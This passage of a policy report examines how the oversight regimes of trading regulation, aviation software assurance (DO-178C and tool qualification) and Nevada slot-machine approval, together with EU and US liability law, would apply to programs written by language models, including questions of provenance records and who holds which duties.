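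There is a good case for giving regulators access to a trading program's code. An exchange's records include every order the program sent but not the rule that produced it, so a regulator may be unable to tell a mistake from deliberate manipulation. The code may also be lost. The SEC could explain the Knight failure only because it was still possible to find out what Knight had done to Power Peg in 2003 and 2005.

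Opponents objected that a trading strategy is valuable only while it stays secret, and that the government should need a subpoena, a formal legal demand that a firm can challenge in court, to see it. JD Supra's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles* quotes Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who called access without a subpoena a "likely unconstitutional overreach". Access also creates a risk of leaks, since every official who can read a strategy could copy it.

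The opponents prevailed in June 2020, when the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal, according to the industry association FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). Dan Berkovitz, one of the two dissenters, conceded that parts of the proposal were problematic but praised the effort behind it. The CFTC's withdrawal notice, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020), states that the agency will not compel firms to disclose source code without a subpoena. The CFTC instead proposed three broad principles for exchanges on preventing disruption by electronic trading, and adopted them that December.

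The dispute was mainly about access, but for model-written policies the duty to keep the code may matter more. If an operator replaces a program every week and deletes the old versions, the code that was running during an accident will be gone when a subpoena arrives six months later. A requirement to keep each version and its provenance record would solve this without giving any official a right to browse the code. Secrecy is also a weaker objection for a program that applies a published coverage rule, because competitors would learn little from it.

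### Aircraft software and the tools that write it

Aviation authorities require far more evidence before release than financial regulators do. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published by the industry body RTCA. The FAA, the US aviation authority, describes it in *AC 20-115D* (2017) in terms of objectives, activities that meet them, and evidence that they have been met. Its EU counterpart, EASA, gives closely matching guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

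The amount of evidence required depends on how much harm a failure could do. Level A applies to software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of the aircraft, and level E to software whose failure would not affect safety. For the higher levels, the developer has to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, which would expose the missing BMI check in the insurance program. The developer also has to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which would have exposed Power Peg as code that served none. Such code must be removed or, if there is a reason to keep it, the developer must show that nobody can activate it by accident.

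Level A also requires a stricter form of test coverage: tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Take the rule that a patient without diabetes qualifies if her BMI is at least 30 and her earlier treatment failed. Branch coverage needs only one approval and one denial. The stricter form needs three patients: one who meets both conditions, one who meets only the treatment condition and one who meets only the BMI condition. If the synthesizer had left out the treatment condition, the program would wrongly approve the third patient and the test would fail.

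Developers often use tools to write code. For example, an engineer may draw a control system as a diagram of connected blocks, which a code generator turns into a program. The developer can choose between two ways of making sure the program is correct.

- Qualify the generator. The developer gathers evidence that the tool itself is reliable, and may then omit some of the checks on the code it writes.
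- Check the output. The developer reviews and tests the generated code as if a person had written it, and the generator needs no qualification.

The technical note *FTP 1055* says that a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. DO-330, a companion standard, sets out how to qualify a tool at one of five levels, TQL-1 to TQL-5. *DO-330/ED-215*, from AdaCore, which sells programming tools, notes that each industry defines its own criteria for choosing a level. In aviation, a code generator that could introduce an error into level A software needs TQL-1, the strictest level, which requires about as much evidence as the flight software itself. A tool that only checks code needs a lower level because it can miss an error but cannot introduce one.

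This system shares a weakness with formal proof, since a program can meet requirements that are wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Indonesian investigators of the first crash criticised the design's reliance on a single sensor and its assumptions about how pilots would react. As far as is publicly known, the code did what its requirements specified, so checking it against them would not have prevented the crashes.

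### Whether a language model could be qualified

An operator who wanted to skip some of the checks on model-written code would, by aviation's standards, have to qualify the model. The argument that this is impossible has four premises:

1. A tool that could introduce errors needs qualification if nobody verifies its output.
2. Qualification requires a description of what the tool does that is precise enough to test.
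3. The applicant must show that the tool fits this description for every permitted input.
4. The tool in use must be the one that the applicant tested.

The first premise restates the principle in *FTP 1055*, and a synthesizer can clearly introduce errors.

The second is a serious obstacle. A diagram tool's description can state what code each type of block becomes. An addition block, for example, becomes code that adds its inputs. But a language model accepts any text, and the description "writes a program that meets the specification" gives the goal without defining which program should result from which input. A narrower task would help. In the strictest variant that Pawlak and colleagues describe, the model returns only a list of permitted steps, and a function written by the developers carries them out. Someone could qualify that function, but the model's choice of steps would still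 need checking.

The third premise is even harder to satisfy. An ordinary code generator has separate parts for separate jobs, so its developer can examine each part and argue that it handles all cases of one kind. Nobody can yet divide a language model's weights this way. The alternative is to estimate the model's fault rate by sampling. If it writes n randomly chosen programs without a fault, its true fault rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 faultless programs, each completely verified. That is far more checking than qualification could save on most projects, and the result would apply only to similar tasks.

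The fourth premise, repeatability, is the easiest to meet, although people often cite randomness as the main objection. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed only deterministic tools to qualify. An operator can now make an open-weight model repeatable, but not a hosted model that its provider may change. A repeatable model can still be wrong, so meeting this premise does not help with the other two.

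The second and third premises rule out qualifying today's general-purpose models for critical software. Developers can still use such a model if they check its output as if a person had written it. If a prover or an automatic test system replaces part of that checking, the developer can qualify that tool, which is much less work than qualifying the model. DO-178C also requires someone other than the author to do some of the checks on the most critical software. Using a second copy of the synthesizer for these checks would hardly serve the purpose of this rule, because models often share mistakes.

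Any operator can adopt the principle that someone must either verify a program or qualify the tool that wrote it. Aviation's effort on each program is harder to copy. It makes sense for software that changes rarely and stays in service for decades, but few businesses would spend months checking a program they expect to replace next week. The FAA also lets companies with established DO-178B processes keep using them on new projects if the processes have no known deficiencies. An operator who changes synthesizers every few months never builds up a record of using one process without known deficiencies.

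### Approval of gambling machines

Slot machines resemble code-based policies more than aircraft do, because they run fairly small programs that handle money and operate unattended in many copies. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), nobody may offer a machine for play before the state has approved it, except in an official field test. Regulation concentrates on the "control program", defined as any software that determines whether a bet wins or loses. This includes the random number generator, payments and accounting, but excludes most graphics and sound.

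A registered private laboratory examines the machine first. It must have no financial interest in the manufacturer and no part in designing the product. Its report must list the hash of every relevant file and describe the configuration tested and any problems found. The laboratory must also attest that the source code it reviewed produces software "materially identical" to the version it tested. The simplest check, described by the test company GLI, is to compile the source independently and compare the resulting files with the manufacturer's.

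*Gaming Device Control Programs*, from Ontario's gambling regulator, AGCO, requires an independent review of the source code of new control programs. It also forbids hidden code that could affect how the programs operate, such as code for cheating, so hidden code is one thing the reviewers should look for.

In Nevada, the manufacturer then submits the machine to the Gaming Control Board, which relies on the laboratory's results as much as possible, according to Lewis Roca's *Nevada Gaming Control Board Issues Gaming Technology Approval Guidelines* (2024). The Board's own laboratory writes an explanation of how the machine works. The manufacturer must correct any errors in the explanation and certify under penalty of perjury that it is accurate. This step would be useful for code-based policies too, because a reviewer's explanation of a program is likely to reveal what the reviewer has misunderstood.

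Approval of a gambling machine covers one version of its software, and checks built into the machine help enforce this. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require each machine to check its files against approved hashes whenever it starts or someone opens its door. If a check fails, the machine is unplayable until an operator intervenes. Games that run from a server must repeat the check at least every 24 hours, and administrator access to the server requires more than one person. Anyone copying this scheme should use a newer hash function than SHA-1, which the standards still name, because researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017.

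The Board also requires a check on results for games that involve skill, where players' behaviour can move the payout away from its theoretical value. After every 10,000 games, the machine calculates the share of bets it has paid back. The machine stops if three calculations in a row differ from the theoretical share by more than 4 percentage points.

How well this works depends on how much the payouts vary. If the standard deviation of a single payout is twice the bet, the average over 10,000 games has a standard deviation of 2/√10,000 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. Chance alone will produce three such differences in a row about once in 10,000 times. If the standard deviation is five times the bet, this happens about 8% of the time, so the machine will often stop when nothing is wrong. An insurer could use the same method with a tighter limit. If its program normally approves 30% of claims,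 the rate over 10,000 claims has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, so a difference of 1.5 points would be suspicious.

In the best-known failure of gambling oversight, Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's gambling regulator, the Gaming Control Board, used his access to source code in the early 1990s to alter slot machines so that they paid out when someone inserted coins in a particular sequence. He later learned to predict the numbers in an electronic keno game, and the police caught him in 1995 after an accomplice tried to collect a large prize in Atlantic City. His case supports the worry about leaks raised in the dispute over Regulation AT. It is also a reason for the operator, the laboratory and the regulator each to compare hashes independently.

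Nevada's rules for outside programmers would suit model-written code well. A manufacturer must review all code that an independent contractor writes for it and keep a record of each contractor's contributions for at least five years. If the Commission finds a contractor unsuitable, it will approve no new machine containing that contractor's code, and it may revoke earlier approvals if the same reasons apply to them. An operator could similarly record what each version of each synthesizer contributed. If one version was found to omit input checks, the operator would know which programs to re-examine.

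The laboratory examines the finished code, so it doesn't need to know how a contractor or a model works. But its standard is easier to test against than those of most reviewers of code-based policies. A slot machine must pay back a mathematically demonstrable share of the money bet, at least 75%, whereas no single number defines a correct decision about a patient's drug.

Cost and speed are the main obstacles. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) set a fee of $1,800 per component for the first four hours of reviewing a change. Reviewing one component every week would cost at least $93,600 a year, plus the laboratory's charges. By comparison, Ni and colleagues' system can write a set of programs for less than a dollar. Under guidelines in force since July 2024, the Board aims to evaluate new slot machine games within 45 days if they need no field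 test or physical inspection, according to Vixio's *Nevada Issues New Guidelines For Gaming Technology Approvals*. In 45 days, an operator who rewrote a program every week would produce six more versions.

Nevada has already had to make exceptions for software that changes quickly. In an emergency, such as a malfunction or cheating, a manufacturer can release a correction once the Board's chair agrees, and must send it to a laboratory within 15 days. For online gambling systems, a manufacturer can release changes with no regulatory impact, such as a faster database, as soon as it notifies the Board. Before releasing minor changes to regulated functions, it needs the Board's approval but not a laboratory's. For both kinds of online system change, the manufacturer has 180 days to submit the laboratory's certification.

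This arrangement would let operators of code-based policies make small corrections quickly, but it relies on the manufacturer to classify its own changes honestly and correctly. The Board at least requires manufacturers to describe every change in complete sentences, in both technical and plain language, and does not accept version-control logs. A synthesizer could write such a description in seconds, so someone would still have to compare it with the code.

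## Who answers for the program in law

Nevada's gambling rules apply to a control program no matter who or what wrote it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies only to software that counts as an "AI system". If a model writes a program and then has no part in running it, lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the program is one.

### Whether the program is an AI system

The definition in Article 3(1) of the Act has seven elements, and most are easy to apply to a code-based policy. The program runs on a machine, acts with some independence, pursues an objective and makes decisions that affect its surroundings. The definition allows for adaptation after release but doesn't require it. The element that is difficult to apply is the requirement that an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

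The Act's recitals explain its purpose and help courts interpret it. *Recital 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It also describes two kinds of inference: producing outputs, and deriving models or algorithms from inputs or data.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and an element of the definition may be present in only one of them. The Commission interprets "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, so whether a program meets the definition depends partly on how it was made. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

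Gemini wrote a Minesweeper program for Lou and colleagues. The best argument for calling the program an AI system is that a machine worked out its rules by trial and error, which is close to how the Commission describes reinforcement learning. The Commission also exempts basic data processing only if no learning, reasoning or modelling took place at any stage of the system's life.

The main argument against counting the program as an AI system is that Gemini did the inferring, while the program only applies fixed rules. But a neural network's weights also come from a separate training program, and nobody doubts that a system built on such a network can be an AI system. A sceptic could answer that a person might have written the same Minesweeper program, whereas nobody writes a large network's weights by hand. The sceptic could also object that if a model's help were enough, nearly all new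 software at companies like the one He and colleagues studied would count as AI. This last objection is weaker than it looks, because the Commission expects the Act to impose no duties for the vast majority of AI systems.

Whether a program counts as an AI system should depend on what the model contributed. In the insurance program, people wrote the coverage rule and a model turned it into Python. Without its model call, that program would have a good case for being treated as rules defined by people. The bird-strike program adds up costs and ranks species, which the guidelines treat as descriptive analysis and leave outside the definition. The cheetah controller is probably an AI system, since it predicts actions from recorded runs. Its owner could invoke the exemption for systems that perform no better than a basic statistical rule, but the Commission's examples are simpler, such as predicting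 tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

The Minesweeper program might count as an AI system even if a person had written it. The Commission includes expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that human experts supplied, but excludes a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a fixed formula. The Minesweeper program deduces which cells are safe, like an expert system, and then scores the rest with a formula, like the chess program. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also lists symbolic, expert and search-based systems among the types of AI system that outside assessors may examine.

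Suppose an engineer retypes the Minesweeper program line by line. This should not take the program outside the Act, because the recital concerns who defined the rules, and the engineer only copied them. Otherwise, any company could avoid the law by having someone retype its code. The case is different if the engineer starts from the specification, works out each rule and can justify it without relying on the model's version. People could then fairly claim to have defined the rules, even if the two programs turned out the same.

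Two identical programs could therefore have different legal status, and a regulator would have to examine how each was made to tell which was which. The recital and the guidelines both give weight to how a system was built, so an owner shouldn't rely on a test based only on what the program does, even though such a test would avoid this oddity and better fit the Act's focus on risk.

A program with bounded model calls is much easier to classify. When the insurance program uses a model to read a chart, the model infers facts from text while the system is in use. The final decision depends on those facts, though the owner could argue that it follows human rules. The natural reading is that the whole program is one AI system.

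### Which party has which duties

The "provider" of a high-risk AI system has the heaviest duties. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Putting it into service includes using it in-house. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. An insurer that has a model write a program for its own claims department is therefore both. If the insurer buys the program from a software company, the software company is the provider and the insurer is the deployer.

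Whether the system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including deciding, on behalf of a public authority, who is eligible for essential healthcare. A drug-coverage program run for a public health insurer would probably be high-risk. A private insurer's coverage decisions fit the list less clearly, because the list's entry on health insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing. The list does not include paying invoices.

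The company that supplies the synthesizer is usually the provider of a general-purpose AI model, a role with its own duties under the Act. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. If the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. These duties do not cover a program merely because the model wrote it. A pure program does not contain the model, so its owner would struggle to claim even the information owed to companies that build on the model. The owner of a program that makes bounded calls to the model has a better claim, because the model is part of the running system.

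One provision might reach further. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party supplying a model, tool, service or process "used or integrated in" that system. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaching this duty.

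It is unclear whether a synthesizer counts as a tool "used in" a system that no longer contains it. *Recital 88* (Mishcon de Reya) supports counting the synthesizer, because it mentions tools for training and testing models, and no part of those tools need remain in the finished product either. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes a narrower reading. He would apply the duty only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. Under this reading, an ordinary subscription to a coding model would create no duty.

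His proposal has a practical advantage, since a supplier can hardly make an agreement about a use it doesn't know of. But it would suit large model suppliers, and Microsoft was among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. The duty exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models, so a company that downloads an open-weight model might need an agreement with a developer it has never contacted.

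These roles can change after release. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's purpose. An insurer that lets a model regenerate the coverage rules every week could take on all the provider's duties without noticing. The original provider must then give the insurer its technical documentation, information about known failure modes and targeted access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be made high-risk.

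### Logs, oversight and monitoring for code

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. A code-based policy should satisfy this duty easily, because it can log its inputs, its version and the branches it took. Article 12 does not explicitly require a log detailed enough to replay a decision, although such a log would be the best way to trace one. It also does not clearly cover the synthesis loop, because it mostly concerns events in use.

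Logging is harder when the program makes bounded calls to a model. Providers must keep logs only to the extent that they control them, and Schnurr notes that a provider using a model through an online interface typically cannot access the supplier's logs. The program can at least record what it sends to the model and what it receives back.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* requires designers to ensure that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". Reading the code before release helps people understand the system, as the Act also requires, but it can't replace oversight in service. Such oversight is hard when a program is fast, because nobody can approve each decision. The provider can instead build in a stop control, send doubtful cases to a person and let staff reverse decisions. A regulator might still question whether one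 person watching a dashboard can oversee such a program effectively.

Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, a provider must actively collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. Even a pure program, whose code never changes, needs this monitoring because its performance can collapse when a form changes. The provider will often need its customers' data to notice the drop. According to the online guide *Article 72*, the Commission will issue guidance with a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

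### The dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties, including those on logging and oversight. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. For robots and other machinery, the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

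Systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could benefit owners of code-based policies, because a program can run for years without modification. An owner who released a recruitment program in November 2027 could avoid the high-risk duties indefinitely by leaving its design unchanged. Correcting one faulty comparison would hardly be a significant change, but regenerating the whole program might be. The exemption therefore gives the owner a reason to patch an old program rather than replace it, even when a replacement would be safer.

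### EU rules for all software

Two other EU laws apply whether or not the program is an AI system, and the Omnibus amended neither.

| Law | When it covers a code-based policy | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Someone supplies the program commercially and it can connect to a device or network | Most duties from 11 December 2027; reporting since 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | A defect injures a person or damages private property or data | Products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 |

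The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to design products securely, list at least their main software components and correct vulnerabilities during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. They must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability. A company that sells an invoice program has these duties even if a model wrote every line, but a company that writes one only for its own accounts department does not, because it never puts the program on the market.

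The Act covers security, not whether the program makes good decisions. A missing BMI check could count as a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it by planting a false value in a chart, but an accidental misreading of 28 as 280 falls outside the Act.

The new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. Suppose a program drives a warehouse cart into a visitor because it was written for a dry floor. The company that released the program could be liable, as could the maker of the cart if it built the program in. A company that develops a program for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so a supplier underpaid by $200 would have to rely on its contract.

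The model's provider is unlikely to be liable for a program that does not call the model in service. Under the directive's recitals, mere source code is information rather than a product, and the model is not a component of the finished program. If the program does call the model in service, a court could treat the model as a component, and the provider could then share liability for a defect in the model.

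Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Provenance records could therefore help either side. Claims generally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, and a substantial modification restarts the period. The disclosure rule covers evidence the manufacturer already has, but the directive does not require a software company to record its synthesis loop.

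### Developers and deployers in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, regulates companies that train frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and inform the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

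An insurer that uses such a model to write a program is not a frontier developer, and the program is not a frontier model. The law places no duties on the insurer and does not require the developer to track the program after the model has written it. A program that wrongly refused a drug to a thousand patients would probably fall outside the law.

The deployer's duties come from ordinary law and from rules for its industry, as they do in trading and aviation. For example, a separate California law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that health insurers use to review treatment, so it applies whether or not the program counts as AI. Under that law, only a licensed health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, so an insurer there couldn't let the GLP-1 program do so alone.

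In nearly every U.S. state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows a computer program to form a contract for its operator even if no person reviewed the transaction. A company whose program orders 10,000 chairs instead of 100 can't escape the order merely by pointing out that a model wrote the code. If a program injures someone, the victim can sue for negligence, and the court may consider what testing and supervision were reasonable. State courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product, so stricter product liability is less certain to apply than in the EU.

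### Who has to keep the provenance record

Suppose a software company uses a hosted model to write a drug-coverage program and sells it to a public health insurer in the EU. The model's provider has the company's requests and perhaps the model's reasoning. The software company has the specification, the test results and the rejected versions. The insurer has the released program and the logs of its decisions. If a patient disputes a decision in 2031, an investigator may need material from all three.

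If the program is a high-risk AI system, the software company must keep technical documentation for ten years. The documentation must describe how the company developed the system, which outside tools it used, what the system is meant to optimise, and how it performed in tests. This covers much of a provenance record, but the company has no explicit duty to keep each prompt, error message and rejected version. The insurer must keep its logs for at least six months. The model's provider must document the model but not this customer's requests.

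The written agreement under Article 25 could fill the gap, but the parties decide its contents, and its purpose is to help the software company comply. It does not give the insurer a right to the synthesis record. Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts, so the insurer would ask the software company and the software company would ask the model's provider. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not cover exchanges further up the chain. For very sensitive material, he suggests that a trusted third party could hold and verify it.

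The software company should keep the full record, because it runs the loop and chooses which version to release. Its contract with the model's provider should set how long the provider keeps the requests and require the provider to confirm which model answered them. The insurer should ask for a copy of the record, or have a third party hold one, because the software company may no longer exist in 2031.

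If the program is not high-risk, or a court decides that it isn't an AI system, even the AI Act's ten-year documentation duty does not apply. The software company may then delete the prompts and error messages on the day it releases the program, unless a contract or another law prevents it. If the program later approves a patient with a recorded BMI of 280, it may be impossible to find out whether the model was ever told to check the BMI.
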